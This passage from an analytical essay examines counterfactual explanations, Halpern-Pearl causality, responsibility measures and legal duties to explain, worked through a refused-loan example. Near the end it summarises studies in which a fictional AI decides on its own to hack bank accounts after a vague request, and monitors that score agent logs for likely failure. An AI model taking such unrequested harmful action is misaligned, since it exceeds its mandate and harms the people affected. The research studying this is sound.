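The results depended heavily on how they measured distance. One black student had a predicted score of −0.77, and the search gave these answers:

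| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Plain differences, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unscaled measure treats one grade point and one exam point as equal changes, although grades vary over a much narrower range. The search therefore moved grades to absurd values, including 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. It also had to be restricted to two values for race, because without that restriction it had set this student's race to −0.3.

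With the recommended distance, the explanation is that this student would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. The search changed race for both black students but for none of the three white students, which revealed a bias in the network. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

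### The counterfactual for the refused loan

The loan applicant's explanation has the same problem. The lender truthfully says that an income of 5,000 euros would have been enough, but leaves out the bureau score and the fraud flag, which contain both errors. This gives her no grounds to contest anything, because the lender has her income right. It is also harmful as advice, because following it would mean doubling her income when 1,500 euros would have been enough with correct records (45 + 15 = 60).

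Wachter and colleagues anticipated something close to this. They concede that a single counterfactual may point to data that are correct and that the person cannot change, even though she could have other data amended. They therefore propose providing several counterfactuals, which the search can find by starting from different random values. A counterfactual can also change more than one feature at once. In their test on diabetes risk, one woman's counterfactual changed both her glucose and insulin levels.

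The candidates for the loan include those below. Their distances use the same deviations as before, and c is the distance the lender assigns to removing a fraud flag.

| Altered data | Lender's sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 5,000 euros | 30 + 50 − 20 = 60 | 2.5 |
| Bureau score of 55 | 55 + 25 − 20 = 60 | 5 |
| No flag, income of 3,000 euros | 30 + 30 = 60 | c + 0.5 |
| No flag, bureau score of 35 | 35 + 25 = 60 | c + 1 |
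| No flag, bureau score of 45 (the correct data) | 45 + 25 = 70 | c + 3 |

The lender has to choose c itself because the formula would divide by zero here. Most applicants have no flag, so the median is zero and so is the median gap from it. If the lender sets c at 3, the nearest counterfactual is the income of 5,000 euros. If it sets c at 1, the nearest is an income of 3,000 euros without the flag, and the applicant learns that the flag mattered. Whether she finds out about one of the two errors can therefore depend on a technical setting that nobody outside the lender sees.

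The method does not rank the correct data first for any value of c. A bureau score of 35 without the flag is already enough for approval, so a score of 45 is always a larger change than necessary. The method looks for the smallest change that suffices, and a person's correct data can easily differ from the recorded data by more than that.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

This freedom of choice is the most serious objection to the standard for a single decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, traces part of the problem to how distance is measured. Features are rarely comparable because their numerical scales have no meaningful correspondence. Dividing by the spread among applicants is a conventional workaround, but it can produce arbitrary results.

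A second lender might use the same formula but have different customers, whose median absolute deviation is 500 euros for income and 10 points for bureau score. For this lender, raising the applicant's income to 5,000 euros has a distance of 5, and raising her score to 55 has a distance of 2.5. If both lenders leave the flag unchanged, the first would tell her about her income and the second, given the same file, would tell her about her bureau score. Neither distance measures how hard the change would be for her, since the spread of other customers' incomes doesn't affect how easily she could double her own.

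Wachter and colleagues reply that the choice should depend on the case, including which features the person can change. They leave future research to determine what set of counterfactuals would be sufficient. That is reasonable for a research proposal, but it would leave a large gap in a legal standard because the deployer would choose which counterfactuals to disclose. A lender that wants to avoid disputes has an obvious reason to cite income, which the applicant supplied herself, and omit data it bought.

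Wachter and colleagues also suggest that a company could offer an interface through which people or independent auditors request counterfactuals themselves, so that the deployer no longer chooses which ones to provide. The loan applicant could then enter a score of 45 and no flag, and see the result change. She would still have to know, or guess, which values to try. The lender would also object that a handful of queries would reveal its whole formula. Wachter and colleagues partly accept that concern, since their claim that counterfactuals protect trade secrets assumes a reasonable limit on how many are disclosed.

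### Changing a number and changing a life

To act on a counterfactual, an applicant has to change her circumstances, not just the numbers in her file. Research on algorithmic recourse studies how people can act to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Researchers including Karimi and colleagues have shown that changing one feature may have unexpected effects on other features.

Suppose the applicant takes a new job that pays 5,000 euros, and the bureau deducts 10 points for a recent change of employer. The lender's sum is now 20 + 50 − 20 = 50, so the lender refuses her again even though she did what the explanation suggested. *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023) warns that counterfactuals can be deceptive for this reason.

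The obvious fix is to require a causal model that predicts how changing one factor would affect others, but Wachter and colleagues think this would ask too much of companies. In their diabetes example, someone would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies depend on one another, and explain it to a layperson. They add that a counterfactual can change income and career together, and that even if it gives poor advice about the future, it identifies data that affected the past decision.

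They also have a good argument for treating features as independent when the purpose is to find mistakes. A wrong entry in one field usually has no effect on the others. The bureau's mix-up and the vendor's false flag are unrelated, so a causal model of the applicant's life would not help to find either. The recourse objection is therefore most serious for the third aim, changing future outcomes, and much less serious for the second, contesting the decision. That weakness is tolerable in a right whose main purpose is to let people challenge errors.

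Advice about the future also depends on the lender still using the same model when the applicant comes back. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain period. But few lenders would want to make that promise to an applicant whose other circumstances might get worse.

### Unstable counterfactuals and Explanation Cards

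With a complicated model, the advice can fail even without side effects. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

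Her plan relies on assumptions the bank never stated. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, a property called monotonicity. She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earning a little more, which requires the counterfactual to be stable. She may also assume that the same advice would work for people in a similar position, which the paper calls stability around the input.

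Moving further in the direction that a counterfactual explanation recommends can put a person back in the refused group. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees and can have a very jagged boundary between approval and refusal. The explanation is formally correct, but the person who receives it cannot tell whether the model behaves sensibly in similar cases.

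Let t be the approval threshold and x_C the counterfactual. They call x_C stable if lower and upper limits can be set for each feature, with x_C strictly between them, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x within those limits. They then prove that a counterfactual which is neither stable nor stable around the input is uninformative, meaning that it provides no reliable information about how the model behaves. Either kind of stability makes it informative.

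An Explanation Card adds this missing information to the counterfactual in plain language. The sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The advice to the applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. This holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 years old in a similar financial position get the same answer. The bank has to work all this out because the applicant doesn't have the model. A card can also show that the advice holds only within a tiny range, so that she knows not to rely on it.

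This answers the instability objection well, at least for models that take a table of data about a person. It also improves the loan example, where an income of 5,000 euros gives a sum of exactly 60, so the lender would refuse again if the bureau score fell by one point. The smallest sufficient change will usually only just meet the threshold. A card could instead recommend 5,500 euros and add that this is enough as long as the bureau score stays at 25 or above (25 + 55 − 20 = 60).

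But the card would still present the score of 30 and the fraud flag as facts. It describes how the lender's model behaves on data close to the applicant's, which doesn't help anyone check whether the applicant's data are right.

Language models raise a further difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. If an applicant changes one word in her application and the result improves, it might have improved on a second run anyway. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, therefore redefine the counterfactual in terms of probabilities. They treat the language model and a classifier that evaluates its text as one system, and look for changes to the prompt that make a certain characteristic, such as toxicity, more or less likely in the output. A loan applicant could then be told, "Without this paragraph, the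 system would have approved you nine times out of ten." A court would have to decide whether that explains why the system refused her this time.

### What legal experts and users made of counterfactuals

Most claims about the usefulness of counterfactuals are untested. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a method to generate counterfactuals include any evaluation with users. Two recent studies help fill this gap, one with lawyers and one with lay people.

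State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of a bank's internal legal consultant and assessed explanations the bank would give a rejected customer. The bank's model was a random forest that refused credit if the predicted risk was too high.

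The study compared four explanations. Two used SHAP, a feature attribution method, one for the whole model and one for a single customer. DiCE presented a table of different counterfactuals. LORE gave one rule that explained the refusal and another that would have led to approval. Every expert saw the whole-model SHAP explanation and two of the others. Each explanation appeared once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had misjudged.

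The counterfactual tables did comparatively well. The experts said that DiCE helped them understand the decision but left them with questions. It was the only method that a majority considered suitable for exercising the right to contest, and that majority was small. One expert wrote that "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly", the use that matters most in the loan example. But most doubted that an average customer would understand the table, and most found it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Another expert thought it would be great for making a customer happy but no help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

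Only six experts saw the DiCE tables, so these majorities mean little statistically. The reasons they gave are more valuable. They wanted to know how the bank had selected the counterfactuals it showed, and those who saw the LORE rules could not tell what would happen if other circumstances changed as well. An Explanation Card supplies this last information. The experts gave much the same answers whether or not the model had judged the customer correctly, which fits the view that a counterfactual describes a model equally well in both cases. State and colleagues could not say that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR.

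Röber and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help more when they give a range instead of a single value, for example "an income between 5,000 and 6,000 euros" instead of "5,000 euros". They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges.

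In the first task, the participants saw the details of a house, the AI's estimate and their group's type of explanation. The group with ranges estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations. The groups with single values or importance scores did not (p = 0.079 and p = 0.163). In the second task, participants predicted the AI's estimate for a new house, and no group did better than any other. In the third, they chose whether to rely on the AI or themselves. The group with ranges chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

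Ranges did better only than having no explanation, and only on some measures. The differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that they "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other types.

The second task is the most relevant to a legal standard, because someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. No type of explanation helped people do this. The increase in reliance does not count in the explanations' favor either, since an explanation that makes a refused applicant trust a mistaken decision more does not help her. However, guessing house prices is very different from contesting a refusal, and people with a loan at stake might study an explanation more carefully.

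### The counterfactual as a legal minimum

Researchers have doubted for years that these techniques match what the law requires. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the technical literature, called it unclear whether and how they could satisfy the letter of the law. The Court of Justice's later remark about changed data offers some encouragement.

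More recent work is less optimistic. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that research meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so. This is apparently the main finding of a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, on which the article draws. The review also summarises the Court of Justice's standard, which requires information to be "useful, relevant, important and easily understandable". An accurate counterfactual about income is easy to understand but hardly useful or relevant to the loan applicant.

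Part of the difficulty is that explanations serve more than one legal purpose. In an earlier paper, Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate sets of requirements for explanation methods from data protection law, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. A claimant in a product liability case, for instance, has to show that a product was defective, and knowing that a higher income would have changed the decision doesn't help her do that.

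Even within data protection and credit law, a counterfactual alone is probably not enough. A counterfactual about income does not cover the criteria and weightings that Germany's Federal Court of Justice expects a credit bureau to disclose when its score was decisive, the logic of the processing under the new credit directive, or the AI system's role under Article 86. If legislators required only a counterfactual, many people would be entitled to less explanation than they are now.

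A counterfactual is more useful as one required part of an explanation, because it is short and easy to check. A regulator can enter an income of 5,000 euros into the lender's model and see whether the sum is 60, whereas a general description of "the logic involved" gives the regulator nothing so definite to test. The lender must, however, calculate the counterfactual when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model, as Wachter and colleagues recognise.

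The standard would be much more useful if the law limited the deployer's choice. It could require at least one counterfactual that changes the data from every outside source and leaves the applicant's own information unchanged. The lender would have to say something like "with no fraud flag and a bureau score of 35, we would have approved the loan". The lender can work this out from its own files without knowing that anything is wrong. The applicant would learn that she has to check both the bureau and the vendor, and she would be less likely to correct one error and be refused again. An Explanation Card could state how far each value may move before the result changes again.

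The applicant would still need evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, draws on 168 legal cases to argue that people cannot meaningfully contest a decision if they get an explanation without access to evidence. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 understands the result but cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. In Stewart's view, most reforms address opacity but leave four other obstacles to a successful challenge. A counterfactual offers slightly more than a bare score because it shows the result of one alternative. But the applicant cannot tell from the lender's sentence about a score of 35 that the right score is 45, and she needs the bureau's records to find that out and to learn that the missing points were lost because of a stranger's debt.

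## Defining a cause when several systems contribute

Suppose the applicant has the records of all three companies, and nobody disputes the facts any more. A new statute requires the lender to state what caused the refusal. The bureau and the vendor each insist that its error was not a cause, because the lender would have refused her even without it. Whether they are right depends on what the statute means by "cause".

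Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates type causality, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which concerns particular events, such as one smoker's cancer last year. If a duty to explain is carelessly worded, a lender could meet it with a general statement, such as "fraud flags tend to lead to refusals". The applicant needs to know what caused their own refusal, which is a question of actual causality, but legislators have no agreed definition of that to copy. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Actual Causality*, a review of his book from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, adds that it would be too much to expect unanimous agreement on every case.

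### A causal model of the loan

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that state how each one depends on the others. Six variables are enough for the loan:

- M is 1 if the bureau has attached the stranger's debt to the applicant's file, and 0 otherwise.
- V is 1 if the vendor has raised the fraud flag, and 0 otherwise.
- I is the number of points for income, here 25.
- B is the bureau's score: B = 45 − 15M.
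- S is the lender's sum: S = B + I − 20V.
- R is 1 if the lender refuses, which happens when S is below 60, and 0 if it approves.

With both errors present, B = 45 − 15 = 30, S = 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 and R = 1.

The equations work in only one direction. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), which explains the approach for a legal audience, compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program. Removing the debt raises the score, but entering a higher score in the lender's system does not remove the debt from the bureau's file.

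An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. To intervene on the flag, we ignore whatever led the vendor to raise it and set V = 0. The rest of the model then gives B = 30, S = 30 + 25 = 55 and R = 1. The lender's approval rate for other applicants without a flag would not isolate the flag's effect, because those applicants may also have had higher incomes or better credit records.

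Whoever builds the model also decides what to treat as background. Halpern calls a variable exogenous if its value comes from outside the model and endogenous if the model's equations determine it, and only endogenous variables can be causes. In his forest fire example, oxygen is normally a background condition, though someone investigating a fire on Mount Everest might well treat it as a possible cause. For now, the applicant's income is background, and the two errors are the possible causes.

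### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases (civil claims for harm). Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, traces it to David Hume's idea that a cause is a necessary condition for its effect. For the loan, correcting only the debt brings the sum to 50, and removing only the flag brings it to 55. The lender refuses either way, so neither error is a but-for cause. Yet correcting both brings the sum to 70, and the lender approves the loan, so the errors clearly contributed to the refusal. This is overdetermination, in which either of two factors is enough by itself, so removing one changes nothing. It also occurs in Halpern's forest when lightning strikes just as an arsonist drops a match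 and either would have started the fire.

The test has an even odder result if we stop treating income as background. An income of 5,000 euros would have been enough for approval even with both errors. The applicant's income is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, while the stranger's debt and the mistaken flag are not. A lender applying the test would tell her that she was refused because she earned too little.

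### Sufficient sets and the Halpern-Pearl definition

Legal scholars have long known about this weakness. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described an alternative, which Richard Wright developed into the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. As Halpern understands the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without that event.

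The stranger's debt, the applicant's income, her true credit record (worth 45 points) and the lender's rule together guarantee a refusal, because the sum is too low both without the flag (55) and with it (35). Without the debt, the other three facts allow a sum of 70 and no longer guarantee a refusal, so the debt is a cause.

To test the flag, we put it in that set in place of the debt. The sum is then 50 if the bureau has made no error and 35 if it has, so a refusal again follows either way. Without the flag, the sum can be 70 again. Both errors are therefore causes, which is the answer most people would want.

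"Sufficient" has no precise meaning here. In Halpern's example, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, so Claire's poison seems to count as a cause. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the poison and the drinking are just as sufficient without this condition, since she dies either way. He thinks a proper definition of sufficiency needs structural equations. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern had already built a NESS-style definition on such equations and given conditions under which it agrees with the definition he and Judea Pearl had proposed.

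That definition has gone through three versions. The modified version of 2015 sets three conditions for a cause:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. Changing the candidate would remove the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The debt alone is not a cause, because correcting it does not produce an approval, whichever variables are held fixed. Setting M to 0 gives a sum of 50, whether or not V is held at 1. If B is held at 30, the sum stays at 35 because the score no longer responds to the correction. The flag alone is not a cause either, since removing it gives 55 at best. Changing both gives 70, so the pair meets the second condition. It also meets the third, because neither error meets the second condition by itself. Under the modified definition,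 the two errors together are the cause and each is a part of it.

The two earlier versions also let us set other variables to values they never had. We could suppose that the debt had already been corrected, in which case the flag makes the difference between 50 and 70. The flag would then be a cause by itself, and so would the debt, by the same argument. Halpern sees it as an advantage that the modified version distinguishes a case in which either factor is enough from one in which both are needed. The applicant needs this distinction too, because it determines how many errors she must correct.

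The definition also handles cases like Pamela's. Suppose a second lender refuses every flagged applicant immediately and requests a bureau score only for the others, who need 60 points. It deducts no points for flags. Let F be a refusal at the fraud stage and C a refusal at the scoring stage. For the same applicant, F = 1 and C = 0, because the lender never scored her. If we remove the flag and hold C at its actual value of 0, she is no longer refused at either stage, so the flag is a cause by itself. Correcting the debt changes nothing, whatever we hold fixed, so the debt is neither a cause nor part of one.

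This correctly describes what happened, since the second lender never looked at the score, but it is bad advice for the applicant. If she has only the flag removed and applies again, the lender will look at her score and refuse her at 30 + 25 = 55. A statute meant to help people contest decisions should therefore require two statements, one about what produced the refusal and one about which corrections, made together, would have reversed it. Both statements name the same two errors for the first lender, but they differ for the second.

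### Turning causes into shares

These definitions only determine whether something is a cause, part of a cause, or neither. Two companies that have to divide a compensation payment need numbers, which two well-known formulas provide.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, observe that when a candidate wins an election 11–0, each supporter seems less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. They define the degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor in question. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, applies this definition to both votes. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0, so each winning voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

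In the loan example, the outcome depends on the flag once someone has corrected the debt, since the sum is then 50 with the flag and 70 without it. That correction is one change, so k = 1 and the flag's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The debt's degree of responsibility is also 1/2, because the outcome depends on the debt after one change, removing the flag (the sum is then 55 with the debt and 70 without it).

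Halpern admits that the formula is naive. He mentions an alternative, 1/2ᵏ, which would still give 1/2 for the loan but only 1/32 for each voter in the 11–0 election.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory and is the basis of the SHAP method. It introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. With no errors, the lender approves at 70. There are two orders:

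- Debt first: the sum falls to 55 and the lender refuses, so the debt gets 1. The flag then changes nothing and gets 0.
- Flag first: the sum falls to 50 and the lender refuses, so the flag gets 1. The debt then gets 0.

Each error's average is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

The two formulas agree only by coincidence, as different approval thresholds show. With a threshold of 50, correcting either error is enough for approval. With a threshold of 53, removing the flag is enough (55) but correcting the debt is not (50).

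| Threshold | But-for causes | Modified Halpern-Pearl causes | Degree of responsibility (debt, flag) | Shapley value (debt, flag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Each error | Each error | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 53 | The flag | The flag | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 60 | Neither | The two together | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which makes them convenient for dividing a bill. But they are the same at thresholds of 50 and 60, so the applicant cannot learn from them whether she has to correct one error or two. Degrees of responsibility differ between the two thresholds, but they add up to 2 at a threshold of 50, so they can't be read as shares.

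The shares also depend on which outcome the lender divides. The errors lowered the sum by 35 points, 15 (43%) from the debt and 20 (57%) from the flag, but each accounts for half of the refusal. A statute that requires "the contribution of each system" without naming the outcome would allow either answer.

### Removing one party at a time

A proposal from 2026 comes closer than any of these definitions to a rule for a whole decision chain. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) are concerned with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools and components from different suppliers. Each component may pass its own safety review even though the combination does harm. They define a party's causal contribution, κ (kappa), as:

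κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with the party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised)

Under the framework, a party bears responsibility in proportion to κ only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The standard is what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. A non-evasion rule assigns some responsibility to every party whose contribution is positive and foreseeable, however complex the system.

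The lender's formula involves no chance, so each probability is either 0 or 1. The probability of refusal is 1 with both errors, and still 1 if we neutralise either one alone:

- κ for the bureau = 1 − 1 = 0
- κ for the vendor = 1 − 1 = 0

The proposal therefore gives the same result as the but-for test. Foreseeability doesn't change this, because a contribution of zero stays zero however foreseeable the harm was. The non-evasion rule doesn't change it either, because it covers only parties whose κ is above zero. If the threshold were 50, κ would be 1 for each company. Both companies therefore escape responsibility exactly when either error is serious enough to cause a refusal by itself.

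Hu and colleagues require responsibility to add up to 1 and assign any remainder, which they call residual institutional responsibility, to an institutional layer. In the loan example, the remainder depends on the lender's κ. If neutralising the lender's decisions means substituting an ordinary lender with the same rule, the lender's κ is zero too, and the remainder is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. The institutional layer bears the remainder when it had the authority and capacity to close the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation, and failed to.

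This keeps the total at 1 but still assigns responsibility wrongly. The two companies that made the mistakes bear none of it, and a regulator or standards body that made neither mistake bears all of it. If no institution had the authority to act, nobody is responsible. A residual can be useful when a harm has no identifiable source, but the sources of this harm are known.

The requirement that the parties' shares and the residual add up to 1 also leaves the parties' shares undetermined. The residual is defined as whatever the parties do not bear, so the total is always 1. With a threshold of 50, two equal contributions could mean shares of 1/2 each and no residual, or 1/10 each and a residual of 8/10.

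A small change to the definition, applying it to groups as well as single parties, would solve the main problem. With the bureau and the vendor removed together, κ = 1 − 0 = 1, because the lender approves at 70. The Shapley value could then divide this joint contribution equally between them. Testing only one party at a time will miss every case of this kind.

#### The preliminary experiments

Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. They ran experiments to show that it can be estimated in practice, but they tested the narrower question of whether a monitor given only the first part of an agent's record could detect that the task was about to fail.

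The records came from four collections of test tasks: WebArena (web navigation), TAU2Bench (customer service), SkillsBench and TerminalBench (command-line work). A converter turned each step into a standard entry that included the action, the tool and the result. A small model then learned to group the steps into recurring types of event, and several kinds of monitor used these types to score the risk of failure. A partial record counted as a warning case if the task failed within a fixed number of further steps.

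All the trained monitors ranked the warning cases substantially better than random scoring did. One variant sorted partial records into a limited number of states that a human auditor can read. In web navigation, the failure risk was 0.857 for an early return to the homepage, 0.510 for a misaligned search query and 0.038 for a task-specific search.

Hu and colleagues then linked states to parties. They took the misaligned search as evidence that the developer of the search skill had not specified the skill's limits, and they took a redirect to an external search engine as evidence that the platform operator had not restricted navigation.

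These results support early warning more than attribution. They concern the first probability in the formula, the chance of failure given what has happened so far. Nobody reran the task without a party's decisions, so the experiments do not estimate the second probability or κ. A bad search query may predict failure because an earlier component misread the instruction, in which case blaming the search skill would be wrong. The link from a state to a company was Hu and colleagues' interpretation, which the experiments did not test.

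### Contribution, fault and liability

Multiplying contribution by foreseeability merges questions that are usually separate in law. Causal contribution is about what changed the outcome, fault is about whether someone fell short of a standard of conduct, and liability is about whether someone must legally pay or put things right.

Causation, fault and liability can each exist without the others. The applicant's modest income contributed to the refusal, but nobody was at fault for it. If the threshold had been 53, the bureau's error would not have affected the decision, although the bureau might still have been careless. The law can also hold a company liable without fault, or presume causation when the claimant cannot get the evidence.

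Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately from causation by defining a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew. Halpern gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

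Suppose that one in ten applicants with her income and true credit record has a bureau error like hers. If the file is correct, a mistaken flag alone turns 70 into 50, so the vendor's degree of responsibility is 1. If the file contains the error, the degree is 1/2. Before the vendor learns whether the file contains the error, its degree of blame for a mistaken flag is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. That is nearly twice its degree of responsibility in her actual case, which the bureau's error reduced to 1/2.

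How much blame a party bears depends on what knowledge we assume it had. Halpern points out that different legal theories have considered what a party knew before acting, what it should have known, and what it knew afterwards. A doctor who did not know about a drug's dangerous side effect bears no blame given what she knew, but may bear a great deal given the medical literature she should have read.

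A duty to explain can leave questions of fault to later proceedings. The lender can calculate that correcting both errors would have led to approval, and it need not decide whether the bureau was careless. If it had to assess fault, it would be judging its own suppliers, and itself, when it may soon be a defendant.

### How people assign causation

A legislator might prefer to leave "cause" undefined and trust common sense, as courts often do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how people make such common-sense judgments when AI is involved. Participants from the United Kingdom and the United States read about a fictional AI system that hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user. They rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the harm on separate scales from 0 to 100.

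In the basic story, the user only asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. Fifty participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. In a second study the user explicitly ordered the hacking, and the ranking reversed, with 82 for the user and 62.2 for the AI. But it made no significant difference whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal.

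The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a human to hack the bank and the human obeyed. Participants still rated the human as the greater cause, as they had when the human gave the order and the AI obeyed. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little autonomy, whereas a human could have refused.

The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user who ordered the hacking, or as the AI that chose it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the developer who ignored the tests and the one who never ran them. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's causal ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

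In the fifth study, the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool received 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user 25.0. In the version with a single AI system, the user had received 50.9 for the same request. The two versions had different participants, but the difference between the user's scores was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

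None of these stories closely resembles the refused loan. They involve a crime, and usually someone or something that chose to commit it, whereas the bureau and the vendor made mistakes. People might judge two data errors quite differently. But their judgments would still be sensitive to how the events are described. If merely naming more components halves the causal role that people see in one party, a lender that writes the explanation can influence who gets the blame without saying anything false.

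### Choices the definition leaves open

A formal definition limits that influence but does not remove it, because the result still depends on the model. Halpern considers this an advantage, since it moves the argument to which model best describes the situation. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows how adding variables can distinguish two stories that otherwise look identical but have different causes. Arguing over the model may be fine in a court with two opposing experts, but when a lender produces a routine explanation alone, the statute has to settle at least some of the modelling choices in advance.

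#### The baseline

Every test compares what happened with an alternative. For the bureau's score of 30, the alternative might be the correct score of 45 or any score the bureau could have sent. If only the score changes, 45 gives a sum of 50 and a refusal, while 55 gives 60 and an approval. The score is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal if the alternative can be any possible score, but not if it must be the correct one.

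If the alternative is that the bureau sent no score, the answer depends on how the lender handles incomplete applications. The phrase "removed or neutralised" in Hu and colleagues' definition allows any of these alternatives.

Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, whether one party is a cause can depend even on options that other parties had but did not use. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the earlier ones, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms instead.

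The loan with a threshold of 53 works the same way. If the vendor could have sent a milder warning worth 10 points, the score would have been 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 with the debt and 45 + 25 − 10 = 60 without it, so the debt would have moved the score from above the threshold to below it. The earlier definitions would then count the bureau's error as a cause of the refusal because of a warning that the vendor never sent.

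The modified definition avoids this, but it does not count the smaller polluter as a cause. Halpern notes that, for legal purposes, it should typically count as a contributing cause. For explanations, the correct record is the most useful baseline because it is the one the applicant can demand, but it works only for errors. If she objects to the weight the lender gives to income, there is no "correct" weight to compare it with, so the statute would have to specify a different alternative, such as the rule the lender used the previous year.

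#### The level of detail

The Shapley division changes when one party is split into two. Suppose the bureau's error needed two mistakes, a wrong birth date from a data broker and the bureau's failure to notice it. The broker, the bureau and the vendor can be ordered in six ways. The vendor's flag triggers the refusal in the four orders where the vendor isn't last, so the vendor's share is 4/6 = 2/3. The bureau triggers it only in the order broker, bureau, vendor, and the broker only in the order bureau, broker, vendor, so each gets 1/6.

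The vendor's share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although it has done nothing differently. A company could exploit this by dividing its work among subsidiaries. Degrees of responsibility are less vulnerable to this, since each of the three parties gets 1/2, but the total is now 3/2.

Even the order of two lines in the lender's software can matter. Suppose the lender uses the original formula but also records a reason code, either "score too low" if the score and income points total less than 60, or "flag decisive" only if they reach 60 and the flag then pulls the sum below it. The applicant's record shows "score too low" because 30 + 25 = 55.

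If the model includes both codes as variables, we can correct the debt while holding "flag decisive" at its actual value of 0, and the refusal disappears. The debt is then a cause by itself and the flag is no longer part of one, although the lender treats every applicant as before. Halpern defends such results by arguing that including a mechanism in the model shows that we care about it. But a deployer should not be able to clear a supplier through its own choice of reason codes, so the statute or a regulator should prescribe the variables, at least down to each organisation's inputs and outputs.

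#### Omissions

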